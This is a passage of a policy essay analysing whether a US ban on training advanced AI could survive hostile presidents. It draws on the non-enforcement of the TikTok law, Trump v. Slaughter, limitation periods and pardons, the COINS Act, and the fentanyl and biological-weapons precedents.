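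TikTok sued, and on January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) held that the law did not violate the First Amendment. The Biden administration, which had three days left, indicated it would not enforce the law either, a reversal that Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025) mocked. TikTok shut down for American users on the night of January 18 and returned about half a day later, after Trump promised to protect the companies that served it.

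On January 20 Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. In the order, *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (Federal Register, 2025), he complained that the deadline fell one day before he took office and said he needed time to review intelligence and negotiate. He extended the pause on April 4, June 19 and September 16. A fifth order, on September 25, gave companies another 120 days, until January 23, 2026. None of the five orders relied on the 90-day extension Congress had provided.

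Apple and Google did not trust the first order enough to restore TikTok. The Justice Department wrote to them on January 30, and both replied in February. On February 11, Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote back that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" over their conduct through April 5. Bondi (2025), in *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, based this on her authority over all the government's litigation, including the power to settle cases. TikTok returned to both stores on February 13. Lawfare lists ten companies that received letters from the department, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Another letter in April, quoted in Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban*, also covered the second pause.

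Bondi also argued from the Constitution that, because Trump had determined that an "abrupt shutdown" would interfere with his duties over national security and foreign affairs, the law was "properly read" not to infringe on those powers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein replied in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025) that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. He added that courts can read an ambiguous law narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem, but that this law was clear. The Supreme Court has let a president override Congress on foreign affairs in rare cases, such as the recognition of foreign borders, but it kept its ruling on borders narrow. Rozenshtein has the better argument, because the 90-day extension shows that Congress had considered how much delay to allow.

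The transfer closed on January 22, 2026, a day before the last pause ended. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together took 45% of a new American company. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors took nearly a third, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly a year of its advertising revenue.

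The new company licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. The law required a sale to end any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm, but let the president decide whether a sale qualified. Trump had already determined in *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025) that this sale would qualify. Ballou (2026) disputes that determination in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, on behalf of investors in TikTok's competitors and a former TikTok employee. The former employee says the two companies still work closely together.

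### Why courts rarely order a president to enforce a law

The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." In 1838 the Supreme Court said this duty does not give the president the power to forbid a law's execution. But no government can prosecute every violation, and courts are reluctant to set its enforcement priorities.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Congress can limit this discretion by writing enforcement guidelines into the statute. The Court also left open whether judges could intervene if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abdicating its responsibilities. A non-enforcement order that covers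 every company and every violation, like Trump's order on the TikTok ban, comes close to that description.

A challenger must also have standing, meaning an injury that a court can remedy. Texas and Louisiana challenged Biden's decision to focus immigration arrests on people who posed a threat, and a trial court found that the policy had cost them money. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in *United States v. Texas* (2023) that the states still had no standing, because one party normally has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes another. The Court suggested that a challenger might have standing if the executive abandoned its duties entirely, or if Congress had specifically authorized such suits.

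A lawsuit over the TikTok orders may test the first of those exceptions. Two software engineers with shares in Alphabet and Meta sued in March 2026, and the former TikTok employee joined them in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government argues that shareholders cannot sue over harm to a company, and that the suit came too late under the TikTok law because it was filed more than 90 days after the last order. The investors count the 90 days from the January 2026 closing instead. In July the appeals court put off deciding whether to dismiss the case. It was still open in mid-November, almost 22 months after Trump's first order, which is enough time for an AI company to train several models.

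### Quieter ways to stop enforcing

If a statute contains a waiver, a president can leave it unenforced without the controversy of openly refusing to enforce it. In 1995 Congress ordered the State Department to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem by 1999, but let the president delay the move for six months at a time to protect national security. Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama and Trump all used the waiver, and the embassy did not open in Jerusalem until 2018. An AI ban with a similar waiver could go unenforced for just as long without anyone breaking the law.

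If the ban let a regulator license large training runs it considered safe, one friendly to AI developers could license all of them. The Commerce Department similarly approved chip exports to China that it had recently blocked.

Government lawyers can also read a ban narrowly, as they have done with the ban on assassination. In 2022 Congress banned from federal devices "the social networking service TikTok" and any successor from ByteDance or a company that ByteDance "owned." This ban was separate from the 2024 law and had no exception for a sale. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that "owned" meant holding a controlling stake, so ByteDance's 19.9% of the new company did not count. The lawyers noted that the 2024 law allows foreign stakes below 20%, which is a reasonable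 argument, but they conceded that comparing the two laws could support either reading. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) objected that Congress had banned the app by name and should repeal the law if it now thought the app was safe. On August 10 the budget director, Russell Vought, withdrew the guidance behind the device ban in a three-sentence memo, *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026).

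Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a president's lawyers could similarly decide that an AI does not "exceed" human performance in a field until it beats the world's best expert at everything in that field.

Vacancies can leave a regulator unable to act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands piled up. If an AI ban required companies to get a regulator's approval before training, vacancies would keep the ban in place, at least on paper. But if the regulator had to order each dangerous run to stop, companies could keep training while its seats were empty.

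A president can also withhold a regulator's funding. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 requires the president to spend what Congress appropriates, but lets him withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it. In August 2025 Trump made such a request so late that the money would expire before the 45 days ended. The Supreme Court let him hold back about $4 billion in foreign aid, finding in an emergency order that the groups suing over it probably could not enforce the act. An AI regulator's annual budget would also expire every September, so a president could try the same tactic.

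### Trump v. Slaughter and an independent AI regulator

Congress used to protect some regulators from the president by creating commissions whose members served fixed terms. The Supreme Court had allowed this since 1935, when it ruled that President Franklin Roosevelt could not fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy. By law, a president could remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two remaining Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming any of these grounds.

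On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction on firing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional, and it overruled what remained of the 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to fire anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises that power by writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. An AI regulator with any real power over companies would do at least one of these things, so a new president could almost certainly fire its leaders on his first day in office.

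On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition," but an AI commission would have no comparable history. A panel of scientists that only published findings might still qualify for protection, since the Court did not define the limits of executive power. But if the panel's findings could legally end the ban, a president would argue that its members were exercising executive power and that he could fire them.

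Congress can still regulate how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to raise the training limit, a president could fire the members who objected, but the Senate would have to confirm replacements before the commission could raise the limit. The rule should apply only to loosening the ban, because otherwise the president could stop enforcement by firing two commissioners. Even with a well-designed commission, the Justice Department could still refuse to prosecute.

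### Why an unenforced ban can still deter companies

A law remains valid even if the government stops enforcing it. In 1950 a Washington cafeteria refused to serve Black customers, violating local laws from 1872 and 1873 that nobody had enforced for about 75 years. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the government could still prosecute the owner.

Rozenshtein thinks Bondi's promises would probably not bind a later administration. The government has five years to prosecute most federal crimes and to seek most civil penalties. If the five-year limit applies to the TikTok law, claims over the earliest violations will expire in January 2030 and claims over the latest in January 2031. The president who takes office in January 2029 will have between one and two years to pursue them.

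In practice, later administrations often don't prosecute violations that an earlier one tolerated. In 2013 Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors to give low priority to cases against most marijuana businesses that complied with state law. Trump's first attorney general withdrew the policy in January 2018, but federal prosecutors brought few cases against licensed businesses afterwards. By then the industry was large and popular in many states, and AI companies might be too after four years of training banned models.

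### A banned training run in 2029

Suppose that in 2028 Congress bans training runs above 10^26 operations, with prison terms and large fines. A president who opposes the ban takes office on January 20, 2029, and orders the Justice Department not to enforce it. The attorney general tells an AI company in writing that a training run above the limit would not violate the law. The company starts such a run on March 1 and finishes it on August 31. In January 2033 a president who supports the ban takes office.

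The five-year limit normally runs from the completion of the crime, so the new administration could bring charges until the end of August 2034, just over 19 months after the inauguration. Congress could extend the period before it expired, but could not revive it afterwards. If the friendly president had won a second term instead, the 2029 run would have been safe from prosecution by the time he left in 2037, but runs from early 2032 onward could still have been prosecuted.

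The company's best defense would be that the government had told it the training was legal. In 1965 the Supreme Court threw out a civil rights leader's conviction for demonstrating near a courthouse, because the police chief had told him he could protest there. The defense is weaker if officials only promised not to prosecute, because that promise does not imply that the conduct is lawful. This is probably why Trump ordered his attorney general to state that there had been "no violation" of the TikTok law. A published legal opinion that interpreted the ban narrowly would help the company even more. Prosecutors would answer that a company with expert lawyers could not reasonably have believed a government letter that contradicted the statute.

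The company could also argue that the letter was a binding agreement. In 2021 Pennsylvania's highest court overturned Bill Cosby's conviction for sexual assault because an earlier prosecutor had publicly decided not to charge him, and Cosby had relied on that decision when he gave damaging testimony in a civil case. The ruling does not bind federal courts, and Cosby had given up his right to remain silent, while the AI company would have given up nothing comparable. It might point to the billions of dollars it had spent on the run, but it would have received a valuable model in return.

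A pardon would be safer than either defense. The president could pardon the company and its executives on January 19, 2033, even if nobody had charged them. Gerald Ford pardoned Richard Nixon before he was charged in 1974, and Trump pardoned the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX in March 2025. A pardon would not cover state charges, and its effect on civil fines is less certain. It also cannot cover future crimes, so in 2029 the company could only hope that the president would still be willing to pardon it four years later.

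Neither the letter nor a pardon would let the company train another model above the limit in February 2033. If the statute also banned possessing such models, as the Sanders-Casar bill would, the company would commit a new crime by keeping the one it had. The new administration might find it easier to get a court order to delete the model than to imprison people who had relied on the attorney general's assurance. But by then competitors would have had more than three years to learn from the model.

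The fear of later prosecution therefore matters most if it stops companies from training in the first place. An election has about a 46% chance of bringing in a president who wants to end the ban, on the earlier assumptions, but only about a 12% chance of leading to a one-party repeal. In about a third of elections, the new president would have to settle for not enforcing the ban. If companies always trained when the ban was not enforced, it would have a 54% chance of still constraining them after one election, the same as an executive order. If fear of later prosecution held them back half the time, that chance would be about 71%. Half may be too high, given how quickly Apple and Google accepted Bondi's assurances, although they did not face prison.

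### Drafting a ban that does not depend on the president

Congress could make the ban apply from a fixed date, even if no regulator exists or the president leaves the regulator without staff or money. The TikTok law worked this way, and also applied to the app stores and hosting companies that TikTok depended on. Congress could similarly make cloud providers liable for banned training runs. They would have reason to refuse those runs, because they would be taking a large legal risk for a small share of the profit. However, the statute would have to define the banned systems precisely enough for companies to follow it without further rules, which is difficult unless the definition uses a computing threshold.

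Private lawsuits would not depend on the Justice Department, but plaintiffs in federal court need a concrete injury, even if Congress has given them a right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not sue for damages over the false flags because the agency had not sent their reports to anyone. A citizen who feared a future superintelligence would have an even weaker claim. A rival AI company that had obeyed the ban and lost customers would have a much stronger claim, though it might prefer to start its own banned training run.

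State courts do not have to follow the federal standing rules. In 2021 Texas barred state officials from enforcing its ban on abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy and instead let almost anyone sue people who helped with one. Plaintiffs could win at least $10,000. Most clinics in the state complied at once. Congress could authorize similar suits against AI companies in state courts, but this would attract people mainly interested in the money, and judges in different states could interpret the ban differently.

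Congress could instead pay whistleblowers to sue on the government's behalf. The False Claims Act already does this for fraud against the government, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that these plaintiffs can rely on the government's injury to sue. But the Justice Department can take over these cases and seek to dismiss them. If Congress took away that ability, companies would argue that Congress had given executive power to people the president does not control. A federal judge in Florida accepted a version of this argument against the False Claims Act itself in 2024, and *Slaughter* has probably strengthened it.

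State attorneys general could also enforce the ban if Congress expressly gave them that power, as it did in the federal law on children's online privacy. Trump claimed that the TikTok law gave enforcement to the US attorney general alone, and that any attempt by states or private parties to enforce it was "an encroachment on the powers of the Executive." California's attorney general could sue most of the leading AI companies in their home state. *United States v. Texas* would be less of an obstacle, because the state would be suing a company for breaking the law rather than the federal government for failing to enforce it, though in federal court the state would still have to show an injury. A company might also move its training to a state whose attorney general opposed the ban.

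A longer limitation period would be simpler. The foreign aid package that contained the TikTok law also doubled the limitation period for sanctions violations under IEEPA, from five years to ten. Ten years would outlast a friendly president's two terms, so no company could count on waiting out the risk. But evidence would be lost, memories would fade, honest companies would face a decade of uncertainty over borderline cases, and a pardon would still end the criminal risk.

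Narrow waivers protect a ban less than they seem to. Congress allowed one 90-day extension of the TikTok deadline, and Trump delayed enforcement for a year without using that extension. The limit did make his orders easier to challenge as unlawful, and it would matter more if private parties or states could sue. A very narrow waiver could also stop a president from approving a large training run that the country urgently needed, perhaps to defend against another country's AI.

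Congress can protect a regulator's budget from later Congresses more easily than from the regulator's own leadership. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money through the Federal Reserve so that it does not need an annual appropriation, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 Vought, who was also the bureau's acting director, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter and ordered its staff to stop nearly all work. An AI statute could require the Fed or the Treasury to pay the regulator a fixed sum each year without a request, but a hostile director could still leave the money unspent.

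An administration that supports the ban could protect it further by getting court orders against individual companies while in office. A later administration would need a judge's permission to end them. In September 2026, the Justice Department asked a California federal judge to end a 2019 settlement over data that TikTok's predecessor collected on children. Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reports that the judge would not do so just because the department had asked. But judges do not look for violations themselves, so someone other than the Justice Department would need the right to report them to the court.

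## Turning an executive restriction into a statute

A president who cannot get a ban through Congress could impose one by executive order and ask Congress to write it into law before a successor revokes it. This worked for a limit on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. Congress enacted it 28 months after President Biden ordered it and almost 11 months after Donald Trump replaced him. But the restriction cost American companies little, and the statute guarantees only part of it.

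### From Biden's order to the COINS Act

Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on August 9, 2023. He declared an emergency under IEEPA over China's development of technology for its military and intelligence services, and told the Treasury Department to write a rule on American investment in that technology. Officials worried that American investors bring management advice, contacts and prestige as well as money. The Treasury proposed the rule in June 2024 and published the final version that November. It took effect on January 2, 2025, 18 days before Trump's inauguration.

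The rule banned some investments and required investors to report others. According to the National Law Review, which requirement applied to an AI investment depended partly on computing power. Americans could not invest in a Chinese company developing a system trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the Sanders-Casar pause. The limit was 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Investors had to report deals involving systems above 10^23. The rule also banned investment in AI of any size for certain military and surveillance uses.

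Trump left the order in place on the day he revoked Biden's main AI order, and he later renewed the emergency behind it. His administration reviewed the order to "examine whether it includes sufficient controls," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Republicans in Congress could easily have canceled the Treasury's rule in early 2025 under the Congressional Review Act, because the Treasury had finished it so late in Biden's term. Instead, Congress put the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, into the annual defense bill, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025.

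Members of Congress had proposed limits on investment abroad since 2016, but business pressure helped keep them out of a 2018 law. In July 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order, the Senate voted 91 to 6 to make investors report such deals. The provision was dropped in negotiations with the House, where an influential Republican preferred sanctions on named Chinese companies.

### What Congress fixed and what it left to the Treasury

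The COINS Act covers six countries, including China, and five areas of technology, including AI. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), the Treasury secretary "shall" require investors to report deals but only "may" prohibit them. The secretary can also exempt investments in the national interest, as long as Congress is told within five business days. Earlier versions of the bill set technical limits, but the final version left them to the Treasury, according to the law firm Covington (2025).

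A later administration could therefore turn every prohibition into a reporting duty without asking Congress. It would still need a full rulemaking, which loosening export controls does not require. Covington sees the Act as making the restrictions durable across administrations, which is true of the reporting duty but much less true of the ban.

The Act also has an end date. Under section 8505, printed in CustomsMobile's *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* (2025), it expires seven years after enactment, on December 18, 2032. That is about six weeks after a presidential election and a month before the inauguration, so an outgoing Congress would have to renew it or let it lapse. A president who wanted to keep the restrictions could fall back on IEEPA, because the Act leaves those powers intact. (Although the Act is technically part of the Defense Production Act, the December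 11, 2026, deadline applies to older parts of that law.)

The Treasury has until March 13, 2027, to issue new rules. On October 22, 2026, it proposed to drop the computing thresholds and ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. The proposal uses the term "super intelligence" only because Trump had ordered the government to use it in place of "artificial intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It covers ordinary AI as well as the systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

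Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reports that the Treasury gave up on thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including drones and industrial robots. This solves the problem of outdated thresholds, but it would not work for a ban on American developers, because it would outlaw an entire industry rather than block some investments in Chinese AI.

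Comments on the proposal close on December 7. Ryan Majerus, a former trade official, called it "just the first step in a fairly long process" in an interview for *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). The 2024 rule stays in force until the Treasury finishes, so almost a year after Congress acted, the ban still depends on Biden's executive order and emergency declaration.

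### Why this order survived and Biden's main AI order did not

Four of Biden's measures on AI had different fates under Trump.

| Measure | Main target | Cost to American companies | Status on January 20, 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on investment in China | Chinese companies | Low | In force | Congress passed a statute |
| Reports on large training runs | American developers | Low | Proposed | Stalled |
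| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Foreign developers | Moderate | Proposed | Stalled |
| AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports | Foreign buyers | High | Published, mostly not yet binding | Commerce Department dropped it |

Biden's investment limits probably lasted mainly because both parties supported them. Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal his main AI order, but many of them had wanted investment limits before he imposed any. A ban on American developers also has some support in both parties. But fear of China, which protected the investment limits because they slow China down, would work against a ban that slowed the United States down, unless China accepted one as well.

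The investment rule's harm fell mostly on foreigners, which also helped. The rule legally binds Americans, but Chinese companies lose the funding. A foreign target was not enough on its own, since the cloud proposal also had one and stalled. A ban on American developers would lack this advantage because it would do most of its harm in the United States.

The outbound investment rule cost Americans little. The U.S. Treasury's 2024 rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, estimated that the paperwork would cost investors between $3.5 million and $8.3 million a year. Treasury expected about 318 reports a year but received only about 100 in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). These figures leave out the profits that investors gave up, but American venture investment in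 China had already fallen sharply by 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule threatened far more money, including much of Nvidia's foreign sales, and lasted four months. An AI ban would cost the leading companies more than either measure.

Finally, the investment rule was already in force when Trump took office. A president who started early enough could give an AI ban the same advantage, but that would only slow down a successor who opposed the ban.

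Four measures are too few to show which of these factors was decisive. But a ban on American developers would lack two of the investment rule's advantages and have only a weak version of a third, so the COINS Act is poor evidence that such a ban could last until Congress acted.

### A temporary drug ban that took seven years to become permanent

The history of fentanyl-like drugs is more encouraging, because a temporary ban stayed in force past repeated deadlines. Traffickers had been slightly altering the fentanyl molecule to get around bans on particular drugs. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily banned the whole class of "fentanyl-related substances," including ones that nobody had made yet. By law, such an order could last two years, with one extension of up to a year.

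Congress extended the ban on the day it was due to expire in February 2020. It extended it at least seven more times over the next five years, sometimes for only a few weeks and usually as part of a spending law. The ban lasted through two changes of party in the White House. In 2025 the Senate voted 84 to 16 and the House 321 to 104 to make it permanent, and Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act on July 16, almost seven and a half years after the DEA's order.

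The deadlines helped, because no one in Congress wanted to be blamed for legalizing new forms of fentanyl, even briefly. It also helped that no legal industry opposed the ban. Its main critics were civil liberties groups, which objected to long mandatory sentences for substances that might turn out to be harmless, and scientists who wanted easier access for research. Congress eased the research rules in the final law.

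An AI ban on the same schedule would give rich companies at least eight chances to block an extension. If each extension had a 90% chance of passing, the ban would have a 43% chance of lasting through all eight. An AI ban would also be harder to define, because nobody can reliably predict from a training plan what an AI system will be able to do, whereas chemists can tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to the banned class.

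### From Nixon's renunciation to a criminal law

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and committed the United States to destroying its stocks. His advisers thought the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons. The military destroyed the stocks over the next few years, and the government turned laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland over to cancer research. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty against developing or keeping such weapons, opened for signature in 1972. The Senate approved it unanimously in December 1974, and it took effect in March 1975.

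Congress took much longer to pass a criminal law against private individuals who make or keep biological weapons. George H. W. Bush signed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 in May 1990, more than 20 years after Nixon's announcement. The act set a maximum sentence of life in prison.

Nixon's policy could wait that long because it restrained a government that no longer wanted the weapons. It was also hard to reverse, since a later president would have had to rebuild the stocks and find new laboratories. An AI ban would restrain private companies that still wanted the technology and still had the means to build it.

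The treaty and the statute can also end separately. A president can probably leave a treaty without Congress. Members of Congress sued when Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, but the Supreme Court threw out the case in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power to do so. George W. Bush left a missile defense treaty with Russia in 2002, and Trump left one on medium-range missiles in 2019. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without congressional approval, but no court has ruled on that law. If a president withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention, the criminal statute would remain in force until Congress repealed it.

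The same could happen with AI. If the United States and China agreed to ban superintelligence and Congress passed a law to carry out the agreement, a later president could leave the agreement but not repeal the law. But the law would then restrict American companies without any matching limit on Chinese ones, and the president would probably stop enforcing it. China might also cheat. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections.

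### The case for acting by order first

The main argument for starting with an executive order is speed. If companies built superintelligence while Congress was still debating, even a durable statute would come too late to prevent it.

An order also gives Congress tested rules to copy. Covington found that nearly all the changes to definitions in the final COINS bill seemed intended to match the Treasury's rule. Companies already subject to a restriction may also want a statute that improves it. The COINS Act gave investors an exception for underwriting, which the Treasury had rejected, and a formal way to ask whether a deal is legal. AI companies might accept a statute in return for clearer limits, but only if they expected the order to last, because a company that expected a friendly president to lift it in 2033 would do better to wait.

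One objection is that an order relieves the pressure on Congress to legislate. When Barack Obama created DACA in June 2012, Sen. Marco Rubio of Florida was preparing a Republican bill to help many of the same people. He shelved it, saying Obama's move had removed the urgency. But the Senate passed a broad immigration bill a year later, by 68 votes to 32, and it died because House leaders never held a vote. The order may have made legislation harder to pass, but it was not the only obstacle. Congress still has not given DACA's participants permanent legal status.

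An order can also turn a policy into a partisan symbol, as Biden's main AI order did within nine months. The investment limits had some protection because senators of both parties had already voted for a similar measure. A president could deliberately seek the same protection by finding Republican and Democratic sponsors for a bill before signing an order with the same terms.

The greatest risk is that a successor revokes the order before Congress acts. If a president banned advanced AI on January 20, 2029, and Congress moved as fast as it did on investment, a statute would follow in May 2031. If Congress took as long as it did on fentanyl, the statute would not pass until mid-2036, well after the 2032 election, which could replace the president who issued the order.

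A rough calculation shows when the gamble is worthwhile. Suppose Congress has a 40% chance of passing a ban before the next presidential election if the president waits, but only a 20% chance if the president issues an order, because the order reduces the pressure on Congress to act. As estimated earlier, an executive order has a 54% chance of surviving one election, and a permanent statute has an 88% chance.

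| | Ban in force after one election | After three elections |
|---|---|---|
| Order first, then perhaps a statute | 61% | 26% |
| Wait for a statute | 35% | 27% |

Issuing an order first is far better in the short run and makes almost no difference after three elections. Waiting for a statute would be better only if an order hurt the statute's chances even more than the calculation assumes, and if the country could safely do without a ban in the meantime. The calculation also overstates the protection a statute would give, because a hostile president could refuse to enforce it.

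### Who would invest in keeping an AI ban?

If Patashnik is right that policies last when people reorganize their work and money around them, a president should use the time before Congress acts to give people a stake in the ban. The investment limits quickly gained supporters inside the government. Congress authorized $150 million a year for two years to run the program, while the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States had a budget of about $45 million, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025). American AI companies also had no reason to want American money going to their Chinese rivals.

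Investments that would lose value if an AI ban ended would help the ban last. Data centers are not among them, because their owners could make more money by using them to train better models. Firms that test models or build equipment for monitoring chips would have a stake in keeping the ban, as would the staff of a new regulator. So would companies selling specialized AI, such as medical systems, that more general AI might replace. Labor unions might join them if members believed the ban protected their jobs. Together these groups could be influential, but at first they would have much less money than the companies that wanted the ban lifted.

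Foreign governments that had stopped their own AI projects in return for the American ban would have a larger stake in keeping it, but they have little power over an American president. In 2015 Obama committed the United States to a nuclear deal with Iran without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. Britain, France and Germany urged Trump to stay in the deal, but he withdrew in May 2018.

The government could create a stronger interest by paying for the reorganization itself, as it did at Fort Detrick. It could pay AI companies to move researchers and computing power into safety work or medical research, under long contracts that would end if a company resumed banned training. That would be expensive, and a president would need Congress to appropriate the money. But Congress might find it easier to fund such contracts than to pass a ban, and companies that came to depend on them would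 have something to lose if a new president revoked the order.
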